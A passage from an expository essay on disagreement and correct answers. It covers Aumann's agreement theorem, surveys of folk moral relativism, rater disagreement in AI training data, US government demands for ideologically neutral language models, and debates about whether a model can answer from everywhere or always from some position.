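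In one of his examples, the world is in one of four equally likely states, and Alice and Bob each estimate the probability that the state is 1 or 4. Alice can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Bob can tell only whether it is 4. Each knows which states the other can tell apart. The true state is 1, and they take turns announcing their probabilities.

| Announcement | What the speaker would have said in other states | States still open to anyone listening |
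|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/2 | 1/2 in every state | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Bob: 1/3 | 1 in state 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Alice: 1/2 | 0 in state 3 | 1, 2 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 1/2 in state 2 | 1, 2 |

Alice knows that the state is 1 or 2, so she says 1/2. Bob learns nothing from this, because she would have said the same if she had known that it was 3 or 4. Bob knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so he says 1/3. In state 4 he would have said 1, so anyone listening can now rule out state 4. Alice had already ruled it out, so she says 1/2 again. If she had started with 3 or 4, she would now know that the state was 3, and she would have said 0. Bob therefore rules out state 3 and moves to 1/2.

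Aumann used this example to show that common knowledge is stronger than it may seem. Before anyone speaks, Alice knows that Bob's probability is 1/3, and Bob knows that hers is 1/2. But Bob thinks the state might be 3, and in state 3 Alice wouldn't know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1. The two numbers are therefore not yet common knowledge, so they can differ.

To prove this, let P be the smallest set of states that is common knowledge, so that both know the true state is in P, both know that they both know it, and so on. Alice's information divides P into parts. If her probability for the event is common knowledge, it must be the same number, *a*, in every part. Her probability given the whole of P is an average over the parts, so it is also *a*. In the same way, Bob's probability given P is *b*. Because they have a common prior, they must give the event the same probability given P,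 so *a* = *b*. Before anyone speaks, P contains all four states, and Bob's average over them is (3/4 × 1/3) + (1/4 × 1) = 1/2, the same as Alice's. He can still differ from her then because his probability is 1/3 in one part and 1 in the other.

In 1982 Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that such exchanges always end in agreement, provided that each person's information distinguishes only finitely many possibilities. Two people may repeat the same conflicting numbers for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree. They may also agree without having combined all their evidence. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, Alice sees one and Bob sees the other, and each states the probability that the coins match. Both say 1/2 whatever they have seen, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have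 known whether the coins matched.

### Different starting points

If the uniqueness thesis is true, rational people should have a common prior, and Aumann's theorem then gives a strong reason to expect honest people who trust one another to agree about the facts. Without a common prior, they may disagree. Suppose Bob starts by giving state 1 a probability of 2/5 and the other three states 1/5 each, while Alice still gives all four equal probabilities, and each knows the other's prior. Alice says 1/2, Bob says 1/2, Alice says 1/2 again, and Bob then says 2/3. Both now know only that the state is 1 or 2, but they will go on saying 1/2 and 2/3 forever.

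On this assumption, Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who had argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann thought his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily" about probabilities. He didn't think the evidence was conclusive, because such people may still suspect each other of systematic bias.

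Schoenfield defends permissivism, the denial of uniqueness. She thinks that what people ought to believe depends partly on their epistemic standards, which determine what they conclude from any given evidence and which they expect to lead them to the truth. Several sets of standards can be reasonable. If someone reasons with probabilities, her standards can be her prior, so permissivism allows the difference in priors that keeps Alice and Bob from agreeing.

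This lets the permissivist answer the claim that evidence can't point both ways. The same evidence may point in different directions under different sets of standards, though it doesn't under any one set. She can also answer White. She will refuse the pills because a random belief may conflict with her standards, which she thinks are more likely than chance to lead her to the truth. She will also refuse a pill that changes her standards, because she doesn't now expect the new ones to be as reliable.

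Uniqueness also has the odd consequence that there is an exact number of black ravens a person must see before she may believe that all ravens are black. Schoenfield doubts that being rational could enable anyone to tell that the number is, say, 28. Palaeontologists who have read the same books and papers also seem to disagree reasonably about what killed the dinosaurs. One reply, based on a point by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, is that no two people have quite the same evidence, because their lives have differed. Schoenfield answers that if such differences mattered, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist has more relevant evidence about dinosaurs than a philosopher who has visited more grocery stores in Ohio.

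Her case is good but not decisive. A defender of uniqueness can say that palaeontologists are fallible, so two of them may both be reasonable by human standards even though at least one has weighed the evidence imperfectly. Permissivists also have to think that their own standards are more likely to lead to the truth than a rival's, while granting that the rival's are just as rational. Schoenfield replies, correctly, that defenders of uniqueness can't justify their standards independently either, but a defender doesn't have to grant that the rival standards are equally rational.

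### What each side can claim

Defenders of one correct answer can argue that questions of fact have one, whether or not permissivism is true. Permissivism is about what people may reasonably believe, and two palaeontologists who disagree about the dinosaurs can't both be right, even if both are reasonable. Defenders can say the same of questions whose parameter everyone accepts, such as whether California law allows a certain recording. Even etiquette partly fits their view if Boghossian is right that a single rule requires people to follow different customs.

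Opponents of a single correct answer have the stronger case on "Is this tasty?" Once the question specifies whose taste it is about, the dispute people thought they were having disappears, and neither Nagel's argument nor Aumann's theorem restores it. Joe and Sasha could share all their evidence, and even a prior, and still not like the same sandwich. Whether given evidence supports only one level of confidence remains open, because that depends on whether more than one prior is reasonable.

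Neither side has won the argument about morality. Boghossian makes a strong case that moral claims lose their point when people relativise them to a code. But someone may accept this and still doubt, as non-cognitivists do, that there are moral facts. To show that a moral question has one correct answer, objectivists need to justify preferring some basic standards to others without already assuming the standards they prefer.

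## What disagreement shows about whether a question has one answer

People can disagree for a long time about a question that has one correct answer. In 1897 the physicist Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, which many geologists thought far too short. The argument had already gone on for decades, and it ended after physicists discovered radioactivity and learned to date rocks with it. Joe and Sasha could argue for just as long about whether vegemite tastes good, and no discovery would settle it. Objectivists about morality expect moral disputes to resemble the one about the Earth's age, while relativists expect them to resemble the one about vegemite.

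Persistent disagreement alone doesn't show which of these views is right, so researchers have looked at disagreement in more detail. Psychologists and philosophers have asked people what they conclude when someone disagrees with them. Computer scientists have studied whether disagreements among people who label text for training AI systems follow a pattern or are noise.

### Can both of you be right?

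In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. The students said how strongly they agreed with each statement and whether it was true, false or an opinion. For each student, the experimenter then picked five statements on which the student had a firm view and said that someone else disagreed. The student could reply that the other person was surely mistaken, that perhaps neither of them was, or that the student might be wrong, an answer hardly anyone gave.

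Goodwin and Darley used the replies to score how objective each claim seemed. A student who called a claim true and the other person mistaken scored 3. One who called it an opinion and thought neither need be mistaken scored 1, and mixed answers scored 2. In a second experiment, with 71 undergraduates and five theology students, they asked whether there could be a correct answer instead of whether the claim was an opinion.

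| Kind of statement | Score in the first experiment | Score in the second experiment | "There can be a correct answer" (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 | 89% |
| Ethics | 2.56 | 2.60 | 53% |
| Social convention | 2.00 | 1.97 | 64% |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 | 17% |

The scores cover only statements on which the student had a firm view, while the last column covers all statements. When students felt sure of a moral claim, they treated disagreement about it almost as they treated disagreement about a fact. But few had one general theory of ethics. In the second experiment, 83 percent thought there could be a correct answer about whether robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is wrong, but only 22 percent thought so about abortion and 17 percent about assisted death. Only nine of the 76 students gave the same reply for all eight moral statements.

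These differences don't simply reflect how strongly the students agreed with each claim. They agreed slightly more that anonymous giving is good than that the robbery is bad, yet only about half thought the question about giving could have a correct answer.

The figure for social conventions is surprisingly high, probably because Goodwin and Darley had told everyone to assume that events took place in the United States. More than 80 percent thought there could be a correct answer about driving on the left. A student can think this about American roads without thinking British drivers are doing something wrong. So people who say that a question has a correct answer may be objectivists, or they may only be taking a parameter, such as the country, for granted.

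Some people appeared to disagree only because they were picturing different situations. One student, who had condemned opening fire on a crowded street, suggested that the other person was picturing police officers chasing a criminal rather than terrorists. Goodwin and Darley left out such replies, which made up seven of 102 in the first experiment.

People also seem to treat agreement as a sign of objectivity. According to the philosopher Beebe's review of this research, Goodwin and Darley found in 2012 that people rate a moral claim as more objective when they think more people accept it. Agreement is a reasonable guide if people have reached their opinions independently, but a poor one if they all learned the same mistake from one another, as the early baboon watchers did.

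### A judge from further away

Other early studies had also found that people sound like objectivists about morality. In one, all the five- and seven-year-olds and 94 percent of the nine-year-olds thought only one of two disagreeing children could be right about whether it is okay to hit and kick others. But Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, suspected that participants gave such answers because they were imagining people much like themselves. Similarly, most Americans would say that someone who denies that January is a winter month is wrong, until they remember that January is a summer month in Australia.

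Researchers asked 223 students at a New York college about two crimes. In one, a man kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive. In the other, a man stabs a passer-by to see whether his new knife is sharp. The students were told that a classmate thinks the act is wrong and someone else thinks it is permissible. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that at least one of those two people must be wrong. The average rating was 5.4 when the person who thought the act permissible was Sam, an ordinary student at the same college. It fell to 4.4 when he was a Mamilon, from an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon, and to 3.2 when he was a Pentar, an alien whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

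Sarkissian and colleagues found the same pattern among 151 students in Singapore. They also showed all three cases side by side to 61 students in Charleston, who still gave different answers for different judges, so they apparently didn't regard the difference as a mistake. In another study, making the killer Algerian instead of American had no overall effect, so the students were responding to who judged the act rather than who committed it.

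Students at Duke University were not relativists about everything. They mostly agreed that someone had to be wrong when a Mamilon believed that pasta grows on trees or that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter, with an average agreement of 5.5. Average agreement was 3.3 when the Mamilon saw nothing wrong with robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday, or with going shopping instead of taking a sick child to surgery as promised.

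A final study, with 90 students, tested whether "wrong" might mean only "unreasonable". Half the students judged whether at least one of the two beliefs must be incorrect, and the other half judged whether at least one person must lack a good reason for their belief.

| Subject of the disagreement | At least one belief must be incorrect | At least one person must lack a good reason |
|---|---|---|
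| Morals | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Pasta and Napoleon | 4.7 | 3.0 |

The students could evidently distinguish whether a belief was true from whether someone had good reason to hold it. They thought a Mamilon might have a good reason for a false belief about pasta, since he may never have seen anyone make it. In moral disagreements, however, they tended to allow that both beliefs might be true but doubt that both people had good reasons.

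Sarkissian and colleagues use "relativism" broadly and say they are not testing the theories of meaning that MacFarlane and his critics debate, but their results fit some of those theories better than others. Suppose a student thinks that killing the child is wrong. On MacFarlane's rule, she assesses the Pentar's claim by her own standards, so she should call it false and agree that someone is wrong. On contextualism, the Pentar means that the killing is permissible by Pentar standards, so both judges can be right. The lower averages therefore favour contextualism. An objectivist might reply that a creature interested only in pentagons probably doesn't mean what we mean by "permissible" and so hasn't disagreed with anyone, though this reply is less convincing for the Mamilon.

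The averages also don't show how much the students differed. In the first study the standard deviations were between 2.05 and 2.28. If equal numbers of students had chosen each of the seven possible answers, the standard deviation would have been 2.0. Many of them must therefore have chosen answers near the ends of the scale, so an average of 4.4 doesn't mean that a typical student was undecided.

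Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo compared the two ways of measuring objectivism in *Exploring Metaethical Commitments* and concluded that the results depend a good deal on the moral claim and on whether the people disagreeing are similar. Sarkissian, in *Aspects of Folk Morality*, calls ordinary views on the subject "woolier" than most philosophers have assumed, which seems fair.

### Beauty, "might" and taking it back

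Kant and Hume both thought that people who call something beautiful claim more than that they like it. In 2019 Florian Cova and colleagues tested this idea by asking more than 2,000 people in 19 countries what they thought when someone disagreed with them about beauty. Answers varied by country, but most people did not think that one side had to be wrong. This counts against the assumption that ordinary speakers are objectivists about beauty. It doesn't favour contextualism over relativism about truth, because defenders of both can explain why neither person is at fault.

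Retraction is a better test of relativism and contextualism, since only relativism requires it when a speaker's taste or information changes. In 2014 Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin published experiments on claims about what might be the case. Participants tended to think it appropriate for a speaker to take back such a claim after learning more, but did not tend to call the original claim false. The judgment about retraction fits relativism, while the judgment about truth fits contextualism. Together they fit poorly with MacFarlane's rule, which requires people to withdraw a claim because it is false as they now assess it. They fit the simpler suggestion that people take back remarks that are no longer useful.

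Markus Kneer's 2021 experiments on taste gave stronger evidence against relativism. He told participants about speakers whose tastes had changed, as MacFarlane's had about fish sticks. Most participants neither judged the old claim false nor thought the speaker had to retract it. If most English speakers use "tasty" this way, MacFarlane's theory describes his own use of the word better than theirs.

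### What speakers can't settle

These experiments are good evidence about language, because what "tasty" means depends on how people use it. They also matter to philosophers who argue from common sense. Michael Smith, whom Sarkissian and colleagues quote, wrote that ordinary people seem to think objective moral facts make some moral answers correct. Anyone who uses that as a premise now has to say which people and which moral questions it applies to.

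But speakers can be wrong about what their claims are about, as they were about simultaneity before Einstein. In Goodwin and Darley's first experiment, 28 percent of the students called a statement about human evolution an opinion, but their answers don't make it one. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that ordinary people believe in objective moral facts and that no such facts exist. A survey couldn't refute the second claim, because even finding that everyone believes in such facts would confirm only the first.

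Goodwin and Darley's students were also more likely to give objectivist answers if they based their ethics on a divine being. Whether those answers were right depends partly on whether such a being exists, and surveying more students would be a poor way to find that out.

### A vote of 56 to 44

Companies train language models partly on the judgments of paid raters, who mark replies as harmful, helpful, rude and so on. When raters disagree, developers often record the majority's answer, which in effect treats the other raters as mistaken.

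Suppose 100 raters judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. Sixty belong to group A, and 20 percent of them say yes. Forty belong to group B, and 80 percent of them say yes. That makes 12 + 32 = 44 votes for "harmful", so the developers record "not harmful". Someone who sees only this label can't tell that most of group B disagreed. The overall rate of 44 percent is little more informative, since the same rate could result if people in both groups found the reply hard to judge.

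We can tell these situations apart by calculating how likely two randomly chosen raters are to agree. Two members of group A both say yes with probability 0.2 × 0.2 and both say no with probability 0.8 × 0.8, so they agree 68 percent of the time.

| Two raters picked at random | Chance of agreeing, given the split | Chance of agreeing, if each group says "harmful" 44% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both from group A | 68% | 51% |
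| Both from group B | 68% | 51% |
| One from each group | 32% | 51% |

If raters disagreed only because they were careless or unsure, they would agree with members of their own group no more often than with members of the other. Here they agree with their own group much more often, which is evidence that something connected with the group affects their judgment. The raters who differ from most of their own group may have made mistakes, or they may have a perspective that the division into A and B doesn't capture.

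Most projects use only a handful of raters for each item, so they could not detect this split, and the label they recorded would depend largely on which raters happened to be working. If the developers picked three of the 100 at random, the majority would say "harmful" about 41 percent of the time. If all three came from group A, the figure would be about 10 percent, and if all three came from group B, about 90 percent.

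### Groups of real raters

The DICES dataset, which Lora Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to make such splits visible. Many people judged the safety of each chatbot conversation, and the dataset includes their individual votes and demographic details instead of a single verdict.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extended this work by asking 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 answers to prompts about gender. They generated the answers with a model that had no safety filtering. Men rated the answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did.

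Raters gave differing scores to about 85 percent of the answers. That figure is less informative than it sounds, because each answer had about three raters using a five-point scale, and even a 4 and a 5 counted as different. Three people choosing scores at random would differ 96 percent of the time.

Krippendorff's alpha is a better measure. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is 1 if raters always agree and about 0 if they agree no more than chance predicts. For toxicity, Ali and colleagues found an alpha of 0.33 among conservatives, 0.39 among liberals, 0.38 among both men and women, 0.35 among White raters and 0.44 among Black raters. Members of every group therefore disagreed with one another a good deal. The groups do differ on average, but conservatives, for example, don't share a single view of a chatbot's answer.

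A low alpha also doesn't prove that a question has no correct answer. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) used a set of 400 everyday rules of conduct, each rated by 50 Americans. Alpha was −0.032, slightly worse than chance. The raters were estimating how many people would agree with each rule, which is a question of fact once someone has specified the population. Raters with the same morals could give different estimates because they know different people, so the low alpha doesn't show that morality is a matter of taste. Galarnyk and colleagues mention research showing that people often overestimate how many others share their opinions.

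Disagreement can have other innocent sources. The survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* distinguishes noise, such as inattention or a badly designed task, from valid disagreement due to subjectivity, ambiguity or difficulty. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, studied a task in which raters identify an unstated connection between pieces of text. If someone writes "She stayed at home. It was raining", the rain may be the reason or just part of the scene. They say raters often disagree on this task because it is mentally demanding, not because of ideology. Sorting these raters by politics would probably explain very little of their disagreement.

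### Training on the votes

How developers handle conflicting ratings affects the models they train. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven models separately on feedback from different groups. The models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic text than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the toxicity measure. The researchers then trained models on everyone's toxicity ratings, combining them in five ways.

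| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Change in toxicity from the original model |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Keep only the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agree | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues report that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did, and conclude that disagreement contains useful information. That is plausible, but averaging did nearly as well, even without preserving who disagreed or how. Much of the benefit may come from recording that a reply is somewhat toxic instead of forcing a choice. The poor result for unanimous answers may simply be due to a lack of training data, since only about 15 percent of the answers were unanimous.

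The experiment can't show which group judged toxicity correctly either. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 percent of the time. A model that seems less toxic by that standard might seem no better to raters with a different idea of toxicity.

Keeping the proportion of votes, which researchers call a soft label, would not reveal the split in the invented example. For this reason, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*) ran a competition in which one task was to predict the proportion of raters who would choose each label and the other was to predict what each rater would say. The data included sarcastic replies, ironic posts in nine languages, and pairs of questions that might or might not mean the same thing.

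The overall winner of both tasks used a language model and gave it as many of a rater's earlier labels as would fit. These labels greatly improved its predictions, but adding the rater's demographic details made almost no difference. Another team improved its results by giving a smaller model the raters' nationality and ethnicity. Still, a rater's past judgments seem to be better evidence of her perspective than her age and gender are.

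This is also evidence that the disagreements weren't all noise, because nobody can predict random slips from a rater's earlier work. On the sarcasm data, the winner's predictions were off by about 16 percent of the length of the scale, compared with 24 percent for a method that always guessed the most common label. The advantage was much smaller for irony, where the winner was wrong 29 percent of the time and the simple method 32 percent. Every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether anyone can predict a new rater's judgments.

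However, a predictable rater isn't necessarily reliable. Someone who has misunderstood the instructions will keep making the same mistake, and a good model will learn to predict it.

*Why EXIST?* is the organisers' account of EXIST 2026, the most recent competition of this kind, which was about recognising sexism in memes and TikTok videos. The 122 teams could submit either one verdict for each item or a set of probabilities. When the organisers scored single verdicts, they removed the items on which no label had enough votes, so a system could score well without being tested on those that divided people most. The older approach of giving single verdicts remains more popular, with 783 sets submitted against 523 sets of probabilities.

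The organisers also recorded the eye movements, heart rates and brain activity of people looking at the material. Eye tracking might help identify noise, for instance by showing that someone never looked at a caption. A raised heart rate is harder to interpret, since an offended viewer and an amused one might both have it.

### Asking raters where they stand

A rater's demographic details stay the same from one judgment to the next, but which parts of their background matter may change. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked raters to explain how their own position affected each judgment. The paper draws on Haraway and Harding, and its title responds to the idea of a "view from nowhere".

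Thirty crowd workers rated the fairness of two short texts, a job advertisement for a secretary and an advertisement for a beauty product. They then marked the passages that had influenced them, attached labels such as "gender" or "class", and explained the connection. Five also gave interviews. One Black woman cited her gender when criticising the job advertisement and her ethnicity when criticising the beauty advertisement. A dataset that listed her gender and ethnicity would not have shown which one mattered to each judgment.

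The explanations also showed differences that a score would have hidden. One woman called the job advertisement very fair, but then noticed that it asked for native English speakers and realised that this could exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly. She had missed a fact that anyone could see once it was pointed out, and she noticed it without changing her values or adopting another group's perspective. Two other women reacted differently to a line about the "flawless fairness" that customers deserve. One said that it made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while the other felt that it called her ugly. They may not have disagreed about whether the line was fair, since both were largely describing how it made them feel.

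The method has drawbacks. The workers took 32 minutes on average, which is a lot for two texts. Some found it painful to recall discrimination or awkward to admit to privilege, and others wrote almost nothing. The labels were sometimes misleading too. The woman who changed her mind about the job advertisement also complained that people on low incomes can't afford luxury products, but she labelled the comment "gender".

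Arzberger and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't say how often people would have revised their ratings if merely asked to reread the text. They also asked the workers to connect their judgments with their identities, so it is not surprising that the workers did. People don't always know why they judge as they do, and an explanation written on request may be partly invented. The study shows what a bare score leaves out more convincingly than it shows that identity caused the scores.

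### Information, values or a shared mistake

Even if the split between groups A and B is real, it could have any of several causes, and the votes alone don't show which.

The groups may have different information. Perhaps members of group B recognise a phrase in the reply as a local threat and members of group A don't. The researchers could explain the phrase to everyone and ask again. If the share of group A that says "harmful" rises from 20 to 80 percent, the question had the same answer for both groups, and the majority was wrong because it knew less.

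The members of either group may also share a mistake. If group B's translation rendered "harmful" as "offensive", its members were answering a different question. The researchers could correct the wording and see whether the gap closes. Ali and colleagues guarded against mistranslation by having a native speaker check their German translations. A mistake that most raters share will look like a consensus, so the researchers shouldn't assume that the minority is wrong.

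If the gap remains when everyone has the same information and understands the question the same way, the groups probably have different values. For example, group A may care more about frankness, and group B about protecting people who are easily hurt. The researchers could test this by removing a blunt phrase from the reply but keeping the advice. If group B stops objecting, its members were objecting to the bluntness. The conclusion that the groups have different values is always somewhat provisional, since there may be a relevant fact that nobody thought to mention.

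Asking the same raters again after a few weeks would help identify slips, because people who answered carelessly are likely to change their answers. Leonardelli and colleagues describe a more thorough procedure, used for the VariErr dataset, that separates errors from legitimate differences. For 500 pairs of sentences, four raters decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their choices. They then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations was valid. In one pair, two raters thought that "yeah i can believe that" implied "I agree with what you said," and two thought that it neither implied nor contradicted it.

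A rater who rejects her own earlier explanation probably made a mistake the first time. If all four raters accept the explanations for two different labels, the sentences probably allow two readings. This works because people can recognize a good reason for a label they didn't choose. The method would be less useful for the deepest moral disagreements, in which each side understands the other's reasons but rejects them.

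If the tests do trace the gap to values, increasing the number of raters from a hundred to a thousand would measure the size of the gap more precisely, but it would not show whether one group's values are better.

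## Where a language model's answers are given from

Even if developers knew exactly why two groups of raters disagreed, they would still have to release a model that answers people in both groups. Some people want the model to answer political and moral questions from no position. Others hope it can answer from every position at once, because its training text comes from so many people. Still others think it always answers from a particular position, whether or not its makers admit it.

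### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government is the most powerful customer to demand neutrality. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions accurately and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Trump's example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

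One of the order's complaints is that a model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its pictures. Anyone can check such pictures against the historical record, so it is fair to call the model biased. But the order also counts using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI. Whether employers unconsciously favour some applicants is partly a question of fact, and training a model to dismiss the idea is no more neutral than training it to assume the idea is true.

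The demand for neutrality also allows developers to intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, but only if the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. A vendor can be open about them by disclosing the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything), the model's specifications or its test results. This seems to leave some room for a model with a declared point of view, which is closer to what Haraway asked of observers than to a view from nowhere.

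In December 2025 the White House budget director told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) allows them to ask vendors how a model responds when information is "subject to individual interpretation". They may also ask for the results of bias tests that use pairs of political prompts, and ask about any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government.

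Officials have since applied the policy unevenly. Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and other companies objected to parts of a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". It requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually, but the government keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", and someone in the government will have to decide what counts as such content (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). In the same month, October 2026, a Pentagon official told the armed forces' buyers that following both of Trump's principles is mandatory and gave them contract templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on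 AI procurements*).

### How neutral can a model be?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no model can fully achieve it. Moderation is itself a political position, and silence favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. In practice, the people who wrote the training text and rated the replies also had opinions. And a model could be neutral on average but still take a side in a particular answer, because chance affects its choice of words.

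These arguments work better against some kinds of neutrality than others. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) notes that John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought neutrality of effect was impossible. For example, a school that doesn't try to promote any way of life will still make some ways of life easier to adopt than others. Trump's ban on *intentionally* encoding ideological judgments concerns neutrality of aim. A developer could obey it and still release a model whose answers lean to one side because of training text that nobody chose for its politics.

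Fisher and colleagues still think neutrality is worth pursuing, because people should be free to make up their own minds and can reasonably disagree. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. They rate each one on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control.

| Technique | What happens | What it sacrifices |
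|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, control |
| Avoidance | The model offers related facts instead of an answer | Clarity, control |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out all the reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | The model gives a slanted answer and labels it | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | The answer stays about the same whatever background details come with the question | Control |
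| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares his or her outlook | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer describes the model's overall slant | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Different models lean different ways | Safety, clarity |

A company can't promise both uniform neutrality and reflective neutrality. If a socialist and a libertarian ask about rent control, uniform neutrality gives them the same answer and reflective neutrality gives them different ones. Reflective neutrality also comes close to sycophancy, which means changing an answer to please the asker when nothing relevant to its correctness has changed.

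A company that calls its model neutral therefore needs to say which kind of neutrality it means. The argument that perfect neutrality is impossible doesn't excuse the company from trying. Judges can't be perfectly impartial either, but people can still tell a fair judge from one who has taken a bribe.

### A view from everywhere

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a model might become impartial by taking in many points of view instead of avoiding them all. He starts from Rawls's original position, in which people choose their society's rules behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, race, sex, talents, religion or idea of a good life. Nobody can tailor the rules to benefit themselves, so Rawls thinks the rules they agree on will be fair.

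A common objection to Rawls's veil of ignorance is that nobody can reason from behind it. A wealthy person who tries still has a lifetime of experience with wealth. Critics also say that someone who sets aside her race may have to set aside what she knows about racism. Neuman thinks a language model avoids the first problem because it has no childhood, family, wealth or citizenship to forget. Its training text also contains the arguments of rich and poor, conservative and progressive. A model accumulates identities instead of removing them as Rawls does, and Neuman calls the possible result a "view from everywhere".

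He is careful to present this as a hypothesis, and describes four mechanisms that could make a model sound impartial:

- The model may reason as Rawls intended, ignoring who people are but protecting basic liberties and the worst off.
- It may produce a statistical compromise among the positions in its training text.
- It may repeat the outlook of the educated, English-speaking professionals who write much of that text.
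- Its developers may have rewarded it for talking about fairness, inclusion and harm.

All four could lead a model to recommend helping the poor, so the wording of the recommendation won't show which one produced it. Neuman therefore proposes tests in which researchers would ask for a judgment with no assigned identity, then tell the model that it is rich or poor, an employer or a worker, and then that it doesn't know which position it will occupy. They would also replace familiar groups with invented ones, such as the Orins, Belans and Taves, because words like "Black" or "Christian" may prompt a stock political answer.

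Suppose the model must choose between two policies that give members of these groups the following levels of welfare (the numbers are made up):

| Policy | Orins | Belans | Taves | Average if the groups are equal in size | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

A chooser who puts the worst off first picks B. The economist John Harsanyi showed that a chooser who has an equal chance of being anybody and wants the highest expected welfare should maximise the average, which here means picking A. So not knowing who you are doesn't settle the choice unless you also have a view about risk. The choice can also depend on group sizes. If the Taves are 60 percent of the population and the other groups 20 percent each, the averages become 4.0 for A and 4.6 for B, and both choosers prefer B. A model is responding to the label if its choice changes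 when researchers rename the Taves "men" or "women" and leave the numbers alone.

Neuman also wants to compare base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the same models after developers train them to follow instructions and give acceptable replies. If the language of universal fairness appears only after that further training, the developers probably put it there. He doesn't think a base model contains a pure morality, since someone chose its training text too.

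The abstract mentions data comparing human and model judgments, but the draft reports no results, so the view from everywhere is still untested. It also has a problem that the tests wouldn't fix, because having no personal stake is only one part of impartiality. The early baboon watchers had nothing to gain from male dominance among baboons, yet they overlooked the females. A model with no interests of its own can pick up similar assumptions from its training text.

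Neuman accepts much of this. He says the training text is not a democratic sample of human experience, and anyone who corrects the balance has to decide whose voices should count for more. Haraway objected to adding all perspectives together for the same reason. Neuman concludes that models should only advise, and that a government can't consult a community by asking a model what its members would say.

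### A position built up in layers

In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) reply to Neuman that a model always answers from somewhere, but a somewhere that has "forgotten its address". They argue that even if humanity's writings did add up to a view from everywhere, a model is trained on only a selection of them, and particular people then shape it further.

Murray-Rust and colleagues prefer to ask about a model's positionality, meaning the location, interests and assumptions from which something is said. They think "bias" is usually the wrong word, because a bias is a departure from some standard. If a bank uses software to approve loans, the law may supply the standard, and an auditor can check whether the software treats applicants of different races alike. No comparable standard settles how a chatbot should discuss grief or write a poem. Similarly,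 someone may complain that a website's "real names" rule is biased, but there is no universal standard for what a real name is, so the company first has to decide.

In their account, a model's position builds up in layers.

One place a language model's answers are given from is its corpus, the collection of text it was trained on. A filter meant to remove harmful material from C4, a widely used corpus, also removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. By contrast, Te Hiku Media built Māori language models on a corpus that the Māori community governs.

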